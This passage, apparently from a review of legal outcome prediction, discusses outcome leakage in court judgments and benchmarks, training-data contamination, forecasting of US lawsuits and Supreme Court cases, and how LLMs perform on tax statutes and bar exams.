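The cause hardly matters to an applicant who wants a forecast, because the applicant has only the early summary. It matters more to researchers who have only judgments and want to know whether cleaning the text would be enough.

### Giveaway phrases in employment cases

Watson and colleagues tried to answer that question with 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal. For each claim, the models received an 80-token summary of the facts, on average, and a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age". An LLM wrote both from the judgment, and its prompt for the summaries was meant to exclude outcomes. An LLM also labelled the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims by reading the full judgments.

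Two law PhD students specialising in employment law predicted the outcomes of the test claims from the same short texts and marked any text that gave the result away. At least one of them marked the text for 289 of the 1,128 claims, or about a quarter, so the prompt had not kept the outcomes out of all the texts.

The best classifier, which counts three-word phrases, had a macro-F1 of 0.623. DeepSeek scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five, and the students scored about 0.51. The classifier could learn how often each type of claim succeeds from 32,030 labelled claims, while the students' instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half per claim. Its higher score therefore doesn't show that it understands employment law better than the students do.

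All the trained classifiers except one that counts single words did better on the claims with giveaways. That one probably didn't benefit because the word "failed" alone doesn't distinguish "claimant failed to", which suggests a loss, from "respondents failed to", which suggests a win.

Watson and colleagues then had DeepSeek examine all 5,000 phrases in the best classifier's vocabulary and pick out those that might disclose the result. It picked 200, or 4%. They used this list for three experiments:

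| Phrases available to the classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | 0.561 |
| All 5,000 in training, giveaways masked in the test | 0.609 |
| Giveaways removed before training | 0.616 |

A classifier given only the 200 phrases beat the students. Always answering "loss" would score about 0.22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection. But removing the phrases from the text lowered the score by only 1.4 points when the researchers masked them just in the test, and by 0.7 points when they retrained the classifier without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers first check them for leakage, because a model can still find useful signals without the shortcuts.

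The results don't establish that. The researchers removed only the phrases on their list, and the other 4,800 may also contain plenty of leakage. If "claimant failed to" is on the list and "failed to show" isn't, the classifier can use the second phrase instead. Masking also can't undo the judge's selection of facts, because the summaries still come from judgments. In the forklift case, the eleven late arrivals would appear in the summary only if the judge had accepted them. The 0.616 measures outcome classification with fewer obvious clues, and nobody knows what the same classifier would score on claim forms.

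The list is also unreliable. A law professor and a PhD candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and they agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek's answers matched the PhD candidate's on 67% and the professor's on 53%. These results are weak. DeepSeek had marked 20 of the 30 phrases as leakage, so a reviewer who marked every phrase as leakage would also have matched it on 67%.

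Some of the errors probably make leakage look worse than it is. For example, the classifier treats the listed phrase "unauthorised deduction from" as a sign of a win. The phrase seems to come from the name of an ordinary claim, unauthorised deduction from wages, which a worker would write on the claim form at the start of the case. If such claims usually succeed, some of the 0.561 comes from legitimate knowledge about types of claim.

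Tests on the original claim forms and the employers' replies would settle much of this, but researchers can rarely get them. A forecaster using those documents would also have to estimate which facts the tribunal will accept, a task Liu and colleagues (cited in Watson and colleagues) called legal fact prediction in 2025.

### Answers printed in the document

Leakage is much cruder in test questions built from the catalogue data that courts publish with their decisions, such as the type of court and the form of the decision. Researchers can easily turn these fields into questions, but the document often states the answer in its first lines. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) audited tasks of this kind on decisions from France, the Netherlands, Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania. Ovcharov works for LawRider, a legal technology company, and had earlier studied a related flaw, in which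 models answer multiple-choice law exams from the options alone.

The audit starts with a keyword scan that uses no model. The scan searches the first 1,500 characters of the text and returns the longest answer option that appears there. If it finds none, it gives the most common answer. On a Dutch task that involves telling a court's judgment from an advisory opinion, the scan was right 96% of the time, against a majority baseline of 50%. That task tests the type of document, not who won. On naming the type of French court, the scan scored 84% against a baseline of 33%.

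Part of the leakage came from how the documents were collected. Every Lithuanian decision had a header from the court website, which included the type of case. When Ovcharov removed the header, the scan's accuracy on case types fell from 75% to 49%.

A keyword scan shows that the answer is in the text, but an LLM might not need it. To test this, Ovcharov masked the names of the answer options and ran the models again. All nine had scored above 99% on the Dutch task. Without the names, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, barely better than a coin toss, while Claude Sonnet 5 stayed at 99.9%. Eight of the nine models lost a significant amount of accuracy on at least four of the six masked tasks.

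Leakage had therefore hidden large differences between the models. On the Dutch task, masking widened the gap between the best and the worst from 0.6 to 47.6 points. Even a high score after masking doesn't prove legal understanding. All the Dutch advisory opinions come from the office of the Procurator General, whose name remained in the text, so a model could still use that name to predict the answer.

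Outcome prediction was much harder. For the French decisions, the models received only the facts section, without the ruling, and chose among seven outcomes. The keyword scan found nothing useful and scored 32%, the same as the majority baseline. Seven of the models scored between 30% and 41%. The other two, both from Anthropic, had the lowest and highest scores, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 27% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 44%. Three worked examples barely helped, raising the best score among the first seven from 41.0% to 41.7%.

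The missing ruling alone doesn't explain these low scores. About 93% of the decisions come from the Cour de cassation, which reviews whether lower courts applied the law correctly and does not re-examine the facts. A facts section is a poor guide to that question, and half of the sections were no longer than 825 characters. Ovcharov also prompted the models for one-word answers and did not fine-tune any of them for this task, so a fine-tuned classifier might have done better. The result still shows that a current LLM can be close to useless at predicting outcomes from a brief statement of facts, even one written by a court.

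### When the model has already seen the ruling

Cleaning the input doesn't remove what a model learned in training. An LLM's training text may include published rulings, articles about them by journalists and lawyers, and later judgments that cite them. Watson and colleagues warn that commentary or related judgments from after the decision could affect a model's prediction even if the ruling itself was never in the training text. A phrase-counting classifier doesn't have this problem if researchers keep the test cases out of its training set.

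A simple check is to compare a model's results on material from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Kapoor and colleagues cite an early example from 2023, in which GPT-4 was given some of the easiest problems on a coding competition site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Court decisions suit this check well because each has a date.

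Ovcharov ran a version of this check on 4,908 decisions from 2023 or earlier and 1,099 from 2025 or later. All nine models were slightly less accurate on the newer decisions, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memory were the reason, the drop should be largest for models whose training ended before 2025, since they could have seen only the older group. Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick certainly fit that description, and they lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, but Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, lost 3.0. The drop may instead be due to changes in the decisions themselves. The check is a weak test for remembered outcomes because it pools all the tasks, most of which concern things like the type of court.

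Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, look for contamination in what the model writes. They study backtesting, or testing a forecaster on past events as if these were still in the future. They give the model a reference date before the ruling and tell it to use only information that was public by then. The model must list its evidence before giving a probability. The researchers then establish when each piece of evidence became public and count anything from after the reference date as leaked.

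Some pieces of evidence matter more than others, so the method also measures the influence of each one. It removes and adds pieces in many combinations and records how much the prediction changes on average when a given piece is added. This average is called a Shapley value, written φ. The leaked share of the reasoning is then

leaked share = (|φ₁|ℓ₁ + … + |φₙ|ℓₙ) / (|φ₁| + … + |φₙ|)

where ℓ is 1 for a leaked piece and 0 for any other. Suppose a model lists three pieces of evidence with influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first is leaked. The leaked share is 0.30/0.50, or 60%, although just one piece in three is leaked.

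One example is the case of Joyce Hargress, who had diabetes and anxiety and asked the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the denial of her disability benefits. The court ruled against her on February 27, 2018, two months after the reference date of December 29, 2017. The model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave her no chance of winning. All five pieces of evidence it listed described the court's ruling, so the leaked share was 100%.

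The model dated the ruling January 11, more than six weeks too early. Its memory was evidently imprecise, and it may have invented some of the details, but it treated the outcome as known. After a checking step rejected those five pieces, the model relied instead on the usual standard for such appeals and the court's habit of deferring to the original decision-maker. It then gave Hargress a 15% chance, which is a reasonable forecast.

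In another version of the test, the model could search the web for documents from before the reference date. The search still returned court records that contained the ruling, and the leaked share was 79%. The date filter let these records through because the dates attached to web pages are often wrong.

Hargress's case was unusual. The average leaked share across 100 legal cases was 11.7%, compared with 26.0% when the same model ranked stocks and 58.5% when it estimated basketball players' salaries. Zhang, Chen and Stadie describe the legal cases as Supreme Court cases, although Hargress's is not one. The table shows the legal results for all four versions of the test. The score for each case is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the party bringing the appeal wins, and y is 1 if that party won and 0 if not.

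| Version | Leaked share | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to respect the date | 11.7% | 0.815 |
| Same, with leaked evidence rejected | 5.6% | 0.813 |
| Search filtered by date | 32.5% | 0.835 |
| Same, with leaked evidence rejected | 5.9% | 0.818 |

Rejecting the leaked evidence hardly changed the scores. Zhang, Chen and Stadie explain that legal predictions rest mostly on statutes and precedents that were public long before the ruling, so a model gains little from remembering the result. This is encouraging, but there was little room for a large effect, because even the best version scored only 0.085 above the 0.75 it would get by answering 50% every time.

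The method can also miss contamination, because it examines only the evidence the model lists. If the model's prediction depended on a memorized ruling but its list contained only old precedents, the method would count the case as clean. The legal results come from a single model, and a larger one might have memorized more rulings.

### What a sound test needs

When only published judgments are available, researchers can still show in several ways how much of a score comes from leakage. Ovcharov recommends reporting the majority baseline, the result of a keyword scan, and scores with the answer names masked. The masked scores should cover several models, since testing only Claude Sonnet 5 would have missed the problem with the Dutch task. Watson and colleagues also report separate scores for cases with and without giveaways, and they keep all the claims from one judgment together in either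 the training set or the test set. Otherwise a classifier could learn facts from one claim that help it with another claim in the same case. Kapoor and Narayanan have published 21 questions that researchers can use to check their work for leakage.

For LLMs, the test cases should date from after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. If a model can search the web, someone has to check the search results, because a date filter alone isn't enough.

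None of this changes the fact that a judgment is written after the decision. Medvedeva and McBride recommend first identifying who will use the prediction, then testing the model on the information that person would have at the time. Someone deciding whether to apply to the Strasbourg court has their own account and the rulings of the national courts, but not the summary the court may publish later. A law firm has its written submissions. The training data can still include judgments, as long as the test data contains nothing taken from the judgments the model has to predict.

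The most reliable test, in their view, is to record predictions for pending cases and wait for the court to rule. This prevents both leakage from the judgment and memory of the result, but it takes longer, and few studies have used only records from before the decision.

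## Forecasting cases that have not yet been decided

Lera and colleagues tested forecasts of ordinary American lawsuits using only what was in the court file at the time of each forecast. They collected 102,721 civil cases that began between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. The disputes range from injuries and contracts to patents and bankruptcy. The model makes a new forecast whenever a document enters the file.

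To keep later information out, the researchers removed the document that ended each case and everything filed on or after that document's date. They let the model compare a case only with cases that had ended before that case began. They trained the model on the earliest 80% of cases by start date and tested it on the latest 20%, which included 20,545 cases with about 143,000 documents.

### From a court file to a probability

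An LLM first answers a fixed set of questions about each document, such as who is suing whom, how much money the plaintiff wants and whether the court has ruled on a request to dismiss the case. It also writes a summary of at most 500 characters. A smaller network turns the full text and the summary into embeddings, vectors of 384 numbers that are similar for similar documents. The embedding covers everything in the case file so far.

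A program then uses the embeddings to find the 10, 50 and 1,000 finished cases that most resemble the new one. For each group, it records how often the plaintiffs won and how close the match is. For the forklift driver, the nearest ten might be cases brought by other workers who were fired after safety complaints. If six of those plaintiffs won, the model gets 0.6 as one of its inputs. The model also gets the past experience and win rates of the law firms on each side, and the plaintiffs' win rate in similar cases before the same judge.

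Gradient boosting turns all 98 inputs into probabilities for a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. It builds hundreds of small decision trees, fitting each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The LLM only prepares the inputs, and the final step applies no legal rules.

The five most influential inputs were all win rates among similar earlier cases. This is a crude version of how a litigator compares a new case with past ones. Information about judges and law firms added little, possibly because their influence already shows in the filings and in the outcomes of similar cases.

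### How often the forecasts were right

The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of the test documents. Always predicting a settlement, the most common outcome among those documents, would have been right 45% of the time. (In the whole collection, 44% of cases ended in a plaintiff loss, 34% in a settlement and 22% in a plaintiff win.) A version given only basic facts about the case, such as the type of dispute and the parties, reached 58%, so adding the text, the similar cases and the records of judges and lawyers raised accuracy by three percentage points. Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the model on some states and tested it on others.

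The model predicted plaintiff wins too rarely and settlements too often. When it predicted a plaintiff win, it was right 77% of the time, but it found only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win. It found 84% of the documents from settled cases, but its settlement predictions were right only 57% of the time.

Its confident forecasts are far more accurate. When it gave an outcome a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time for plaintiff wins and 95% for plaintiff losses. But only about 7,000 of the 143,000 documents, or one in twenty, get such a forecast, and accuracy on the rest is about 59%. Some of the confident forecasts may also come late in a dispute, because the inputs include rulings on earlier motions, which can decide most of a dispute without ending the case.

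Parties often settle in private and then ask the court to dismiss the case, and the court record doesn't distinguish these dismissals from others. Lera and colleagues count all of them as losses. Their settlement rate of 34% is well below the two-thirds that an earlier study estimated for two federal districts. A plaintiff who is told that a loss is 92% likely might therefore have a fair chance of being paid something.

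### Entropy as a measure of difficulty

Accuracy describes a whole set of forecasts. To describe how uncertain a single forecast is, Lera and colleagues use entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the three outcomes. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 if one outcome has a probability of 1 and reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits if all three are equally likely.

| Probabilities | Contribution of each outcome | Entropy |
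|---|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.15 | 0.48 bits |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.50 | 1.56 bits |

The second forecast gives one outcome a higher probability than the others, but it is almost as uncertain as no forecast. Lera and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make every value about 31% smaller than it would be in bits, so the figures below are converted to bits.

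Entropy is calculated from the forecast, so it indicates how hard a case is only if the probabilities are reasonably calibrated. A useless model that always gave each of three outcomes a probability of one third would make every lawsuit look as hard as possible.

By this measure, injury cases are the easiest to predict, and business, intellectual property and property disputes are the hardest. State cases are easier than federal ones, probably because state courts handle so many routine claims. Cases with a company on either side are harder than cases between individuals. Characteristics like these explain 35% of the variation in entropy.

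The extra inputs helped mostly where the outcome was already fairly clear. In the group of documents with the lowest entropy, the basic and full models disagreed only 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the group with the highest entropy, they disagreed 45% of the time, and neither was right much more often than the other.

### Why more filings did not bring more certainty

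The average entropy rose from about 1.11 bits among the earliest documents to 1.27 among the latest, even though a lawyer would expect a case to become clearer as evidence comes in and the judge rules on motions.

This rise comes from a change in the mix of cases. Suppose half of a court's cases are easy and end within months, while the other half are hard and last for years. Documents from the third year then come only from hard cases, so average entropy goes up although no case has become harder. When Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same length, entropy stayed at about 1.2 bits throughout, and long cases were already hard to predict at the first filing.

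That explains why entropy doesn't rise within a case, but not why it doesn't fall. One reason may be that the parties answer each other's filings. The forklift driver files a statement about the brakes, the company files one about his lateness, and together they favor neither side. Another may be that a ruling that settles a dispute tends to end the case, and the researchers had to remove the final ruling. They also left out exhibits because they judged that these rarely bear on the merits, so a timesheet attached as evidence would reach the model only if a brief discussed it. The parties may also be learning a great deal from witnesses and negotiations that never enters the public file.

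### Which disputes reach a judge

Settlement also affects what can be learned from decided cases. The standard account is a 1984 model by Priest and Klein, in which the two sides go to trial if their estimates of the plaintiff's chances differ by more than a settlement would save:

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > total cost of going on

Say the driver's claim is worth $50,000 and going to trial would cost each side $10,000. If he puts his chances at 60%, he expects $30,000 from a trial, or $20,000 after costs. If the company puts his chances at 30%, it expects to lose $15,000 plus its costs, or $25,000. Any payment between $20,000 and $25,000 leaves both better off. But if the driver thinks he has an 80% chance, he won't accept less than $30,000, which is more than the company would pay, so the case goes to trial.

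Such gaps are more likely when the outcome is uncertain, so the cases that courts decide should be harder to predict than disputes in general. A model trained only on judgments learns from this unusual group of disputes.

Lera and colleagues found only part of the expected pattern. More than half of the documents with low to middling entropy came from cases that later settled. The share fell to about a third for the most uncertain cases, as the theory suggests, but also to about a quarter for the clearest ones, which should have been the easiest to settle. Many clear cases may never involve bargaining, because the defendant doesn't respond or the court throws out a weak claim. Part of the pattern also follows from the entropy measure itself, since a very uncertain forecast has to give settlement a probability of about a third.

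### Early forecasts of the US Supreme Court

There are far fewer Supreme Court cases to forecast, with fewer than 60 argued in a typical recent year, but people have been forecasting them for longer. In the contest mentioned in the first section, a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of the cases in the 2002 term, while individual legal experts correctly predicted 59%. The experts had to make their predictions before oral argument, when the justices question both sides' lawyers.

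Katz and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any period, so they predicted each term from 1816 to 2015 using only data from earlier terms. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, reports that they correctly predicted 70% of cases and 72% of votes. However, one of their inputs was the time of the decision, which isn't known in advance. When Stiglitz reran the method on the 2024 term using only what was known at oral argument, it correctly predicted 73% of cases. The Court reversed in the same share of cases, so predicting reversal every time would have been just as accurate.

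Human forecasters have improved since 2002, or at least have had better conditions. In 2009, Josh Blackman, one of Katz's co-authors, started FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the Court's decisions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), he recalls that the best players got up to 85% of cases right and the algorithm about 70% at its peak. He also writes that a current AI agent would be far more accurate than the algorithm, though this is an experienced observer's untested opinion.

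### A language model trained on the justices' votes

Stiglitz fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open LLM from 2024, on about 14 years of the Court's cases and tested it on the term that began in October 2024. Other LLMs first extracted the main points from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. The fine-tuned model then estimated each justice's probability of voting to reverse.

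To predict the winner, Stiglitz simulated each case 10,000 times, drawing nine votes from these probabilities each time, and counted how often at least five were for reversal. The simulation allows the votes to be correlated because the justices don't vote independently.

| Forecasts for the 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
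| FantasySCOTUS crowd | about 80% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, inputs known at argument | 68% | 73% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The model was more accurate than the crowd at predicting case outcomes but less accurate at predicting individual votes. This is possible because getting the outcome right depends on which votes a forecaster gets wrong, as well as how many. In a 5–4 decision, a forecaster can get eight votes right and still name the wrong winner. The crowd had an advantage because its members could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before the ruling.

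The 82% comes from only 56 cases, of which the model got 46 right. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 56) ≈ 0.10

so the model's underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 92%. That range includes both the crowd's 76% and the 73% for always predicting reversal. The lead over the crowd amounts to three or four cases.

Comparing the model with "always reverse" case by case is a little more informative. The two differ only when the model predicts that the Court will affirm, which it did nine times, seven of them correctly. If each of those nine predictions had been a coin toss, at least seven would have been right about 9% of the time. This is decent evidence that the model improves on "always reverse", but one more term of cases could easily change that conclusion.

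Its probabilities were more useful than a plain "reverse" or "affirm". On average, they differed from the observed frequencies by about six percentage points. The Brier score for votes, which is the average squared error, was 0.17 (lower is better). Stiglitz compares this with the 0.35 scored by always predicting reversal with certainty. A fairer comparison is always predicting a 65% chance of reversal, which would score about 0.23.

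Leakage is less of a worry here than with facts taken from judgments. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the term began, so its original training text can't have included the rulings. But if any of the LLMs that extracted the main points were trained on text from after the rulings, their descriptions of a case could have included hints about the outcome.

The Court unanimously affirmed the lower court in six cases, including the one that upheld the law against TikTok, and the model got five of them wrong. When the signals in a case are weak, it predicts reversal, the more common outcome. It also relies on the justices' ideology. In *Thompson v. United States*, the Court held that a law against false statements doesn't cover statements that are merely misleading. The model predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually skeptical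 of criminal defendants, but they followed the wording of the law and voted to reverse.

### What oral argument adds

Stiglitz trained a second version without the hearing transcripts. It got 40 of the 56 cases right, compared with 46 for the version with transcripts and 41 for always predicting reversal. The model's advantage over always predicting reversal in this term therefore depended entirely on the transcripts, though the difference of six cases between the two versions is again small.

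The transcripts help because justices tend to press the side they doubt. Chief Justice Roberts counted questions in 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. The model used how often each justice questioned each side, the tone of the questions and who interrupted whom. Adding this information raised the share of votes to affirm that the model correctly predicted from 30% to 61%.

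Adding the transcripts raised accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but hardly changed it for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. Without the transcripts, predictions of Gorsuch's votes were about 55% accurate, close to chance.

Oral argument can also mislead. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) describes *Chatrie v. United States*, in which police used a warrant to obtain Google location data for phones near a bank robbery. After the hearing, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow such warrants. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

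Timing limits the value of these forecasts to the parties. By oral argument, they have already paid for the appeal and written their briefs. Someone deciding whether to appeal would have only the weaker kind of forecast, and it would be based on less information because the briefs don't exist yet.

### General-purpose models in the 2025 term

Stiglitz also mentions a study by Haim and colleagues in which LLMs that were only prompted correctly predicted 76% to 82% of cases from the 2023 term, slightly fewer than the human crowd did. Those rulings were public by mid-2024, so newer models' training data may include them.

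*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. This was a cleaner test because all four models came out before the term began in October 2025, so their training text could not contain the results. Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual justices came from the Court's normal division between six conservatives and three liberals.

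A forecaster can get most votes right without analyzing any legal question. In an invented example, a forecaster always predicts that the six conservatives will outvote the three liberals. Of ten cases, four end that way, four are unanimous for the side the conservatives were expected to favor, and two are unanimous for the other side. The forecaster gets 9 votes right in each of the first four cases, 6 in each of the next four and 3 in each of the last two. That is 66 of 90 votes, or 73%, but the full line-up was right in only four of the ten cases.

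The four LLMs made this kind of mistake by predicting too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds. A test of such a model should therefore compare its predicted votes with those from a simple rule based on ideology, as well as with always predicting reversal.

These models are also more than a year old. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the writer Scott Alexander reports that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on standard forecasting questions. Whether the Court will reverse a particular decision is that kind of question, so today's systems would probably do better than the four from 2025. How much better depends partly on whether they can recognise when the Court could decide a political case on technical grounds to avoid the political question.

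*Chatrie* was a small test of commercial legal products. For National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026), lawyers gave CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis Protégé the same briefs and transcript and published the answers before the ruling. All three platforms predicted a reversal in Chatrie's favor, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. Unlike the press reports, they were right about the Court's direction on the search question, but they were wrong about the vote. The lawyers ran each platform only once, on one case, and the Court reverses about two-thirds of the time anyway.

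The best-known forecaster of this sort is SCOTUSbot, which The Economist has run since the summer of 2025. It builds a "digital twin" of each justice from votes, speeches and writings, then uses the twins to predict the outcome of a case. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* describes two earlier versions as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings, which is too vague to compare with the figures above. According to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*, the bot predicted that President Trump would lose the birthright citizenship case, and he did. The correct forecast is weak evidence of the bot's skill, because most observers had expected the same result.

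### Are hard cases unpredictable in principle?

Legal theorists call a case easy if the law settles who should win, and hard if the law leaves that open. If a hard case has no answer until the judge chooses one, better documents won't change that. Lera and colleagues' hardest cases seem to fit this description, because the extra inputs didn't improve predictions for them. But the extra inputs would also have failed to help if the deciding facts were in a witness's memory or a private email. Lera and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, and they treat the predictability they measured as a minimum.

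The Supreme Court results suggest that missing information explains at least part of the errors. Given only the briefs and the lower court's decision, the model predicted Gorsuch's votes with accuracy close to chance. With the transcripts, its accuracy rose to 70%. The cases and the law were the same, so much of the apparent randomness came from information the model hadn't been given. The crowd predicted votes more accurately than the model, which also suggests that the model lacked useful information.

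Stiglitz also uses the model to study which areas of law are clear enough to guide people. The model predicted all eight civil rights cases correctly but only six of the ten on criminal procedure, which might suggest that judges have more discretion in criminal procedure. But with only ten cases, the model's true accuracy in that area could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. Stiglitz acknowledges the small samples and adds that defendants facing prison may pursue weaker arguments than other litigants would.

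A case can be predictable even when the law is unclear. The model did best on the cases decided in June, at 90%, and Stiglitz's explanation is that many of these divide the justices along familiar ideological lines. A forecaster can get such a case right by knowing who sits on the Court. If two justices retired, the forecast might change even though the statute and the precedents stayed the same. In ordinary courts, the outcome of a debt claim can be predictable because the defendant never responds.

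Forecasts can also be correct when the legal question is hard. In *Chatrie*, the appeals court judges split seven to seven on whether there had been a search, and one judge left the question open. That is a hard question by any normal standard, yet all three platforms predicted the direction of the ruling. To separate legal difficulty from missing information, researchers would need to record which legal question decided each case and what each side knew privately, but public court files contain little of that private information.

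## Answering legal questions without looking anything up

Suppose the forklift driver's lawyer asks an LLM whether the law protects a worker who reported a danger only to a supervisor. If the model has no search tool or documents, it has to answer from what it learned in training.

A language model learns to predict text and has no stored copy of a statute to consult. It will usually get a rule right if thousands of its training texts state that rule in similar words. If few texts mention the rule, or a legislature changed it after the training cutoff, the model may give an old version or another country's rule, and the answer will be as fluent as a correct one.

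Some test questions only require recall. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) quotes a question from Ukraine's exam for appeal judges that asks what a person under 14 may do without an adult. The answer, "perform minor everyday transactions", comes from a single article of the Civil Code. Other tests supply the rule and ask how it applies to a set of facts. Open questions, which are common in law school exams, describe a dispute and ask for a written analysis, so the model must also work out which rules matter.

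### A benefit rule, step by step

Even a short rule leaves room for several mistakes. Take an invented heating grant:

1. A household receives $1,200 a year, minus 20% of any income above $20,000.
2. Income means wages and pensions, but not child support.
3. If anyone in the household is 75 or older, the threshold is $22,000 instead.

Ana earns $23,000 and receives $3,000 in child support. She lives with her father, who is 78 and has a pension of $2,000. Their income under the rule is $25,000, because child support doesn't count. The father's age raises the threshold to $22,000, so their income is $3,000 above it. The household's benefit falls by 20% of that excess, or $600, which leaves $600.

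| Mistake | Calculation | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 − 0.2 × (25,000 − 22,000) | $600 |
| Wrong definition: counts child support | 1,200 − 0.2 × (28,000 − 22,000) | $0 |
| Missed exception: ignores the father's age | 1,200 − 0.2 × (25,000 − 20,000) | $200 |
| Wrong arithmetic: takes 20% of 3,000 as 300 | 1,200 − 300 | $900 |
| Ignores both the father's age and his pension | 1,200 − 0.2 × (23,000 − 20,000) | $600 |

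In the last row, two mistakes cancel out. A test that marks only the final figure would count that answer as correct.

### Calculating tax from a statute

The StAtutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA) is a larger test of the same kind. It contains nine lightly edited sections of the US federal tax code and 376 invented cases, according to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). In 276 cases the model must decide whether a section applies, and in the other 100 it must work out how much tax someone owes. The model receives the statutes along with the case, so SARA tests how well it applies rules and depends little on memory.

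On the 100 tax calculations, GPT-4.1 got 48 right to the nearest dollar, o3 got 56, DeepSeek-R1 got 74 and GPT-5 got 76. Always answering "$0" would get five right.

Jurayj and colleagues also had the models translate the statutes and facts into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and left the calculation to the program. This raised o3's score from 56 to 75 but lowered GPT-5's from 76 to 53, because 34 of GPT-5's programs produced no usable answer.

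Scores from September 2026 look higher, partly because the marking was more lenient. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six models 91 of the tax cases and accepted any answer within 10% of the right one, although an error of 10% matters in a tax bill. Four models scored between 89% and 97%. The best, GPT-5 mini, scored 96.7%, but only 87.9% of its answers were within 1% of the right one.

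The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored far lower, at 29.7% and 17.9%. The test required a single number as output, and unlike the four successful models, these two didn't work through the problem first in their default settings. Their low scores probably reflect the difficulty of doing a long calculation without intermediate steps more than a poor grasp of tax law.

Clients also give advisers conflicting facts. In one SARA case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, her husband Bob earned nothing, and they filed separate tax returns, so Alice owes $6,621. Sadowski and Chudziak added a sentence saying the couple filed jointly, which contradicts the original facts and could change the tax. The prompt allowed the models to return no answer, but GPT-5 mini still returned $6,621. Across 108 contradictory cases, the four accurate models gave the original case's answer 63% to 76% of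 the time.

The same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions when the researchers asked them to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. Adding this check before accepting an answer lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most about five points. The check worked least well when a case mentioned a child but also stated that the taxpayer had no dependents. These facts don't necessarily conflict, because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions.

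### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known result on legal questions is from March 2023, when OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The Uniform Bar Exam is half multiple choice and half written. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports a total of about 297 points, above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam. GPT-4 beat the average human in five of the seven multiple-choice subjects and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written tasks.

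Passing is one claim and the 90th percentile is another, because a percentile depends on who else is in the group. The 90th percentile seems to have come from a chart of people who took the Illinois exam in February. Most February candidates have already failed in July, and repeat candidates score much lower. A later re-analysis compared GPT-4's score with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Written part |
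|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | about 69th |
| July candidates | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume the scores follow a bell curve, but the change is still large. GPT-4 did better than most first-time test-takers, but its written answers were weak compared with those of people who went on to qualify as lawyers. The re-analysis reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but raised doubts about how the written answers had been graded, so the written percentiles may also be too high.

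### Newer models on other countries' exams

Models have improved much since GPT-4, most clearly on questions with fixed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top human score on all four objective exams in the 2025 results of *Are LLMs Court-Ready?*, a study of Indian law exams. It led by about 25 points on the exam for Delhi's higher judicial service.

Results on written exams are more mixed. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) tested models on two Taiwanese exams and used LLMs to mark the answers. Five models reached the pass mark for the bar exam, which admits roughly the top third of candidates, and the best three came close to the average score of those admitted. No model passed the exam for judges and prosecutors.

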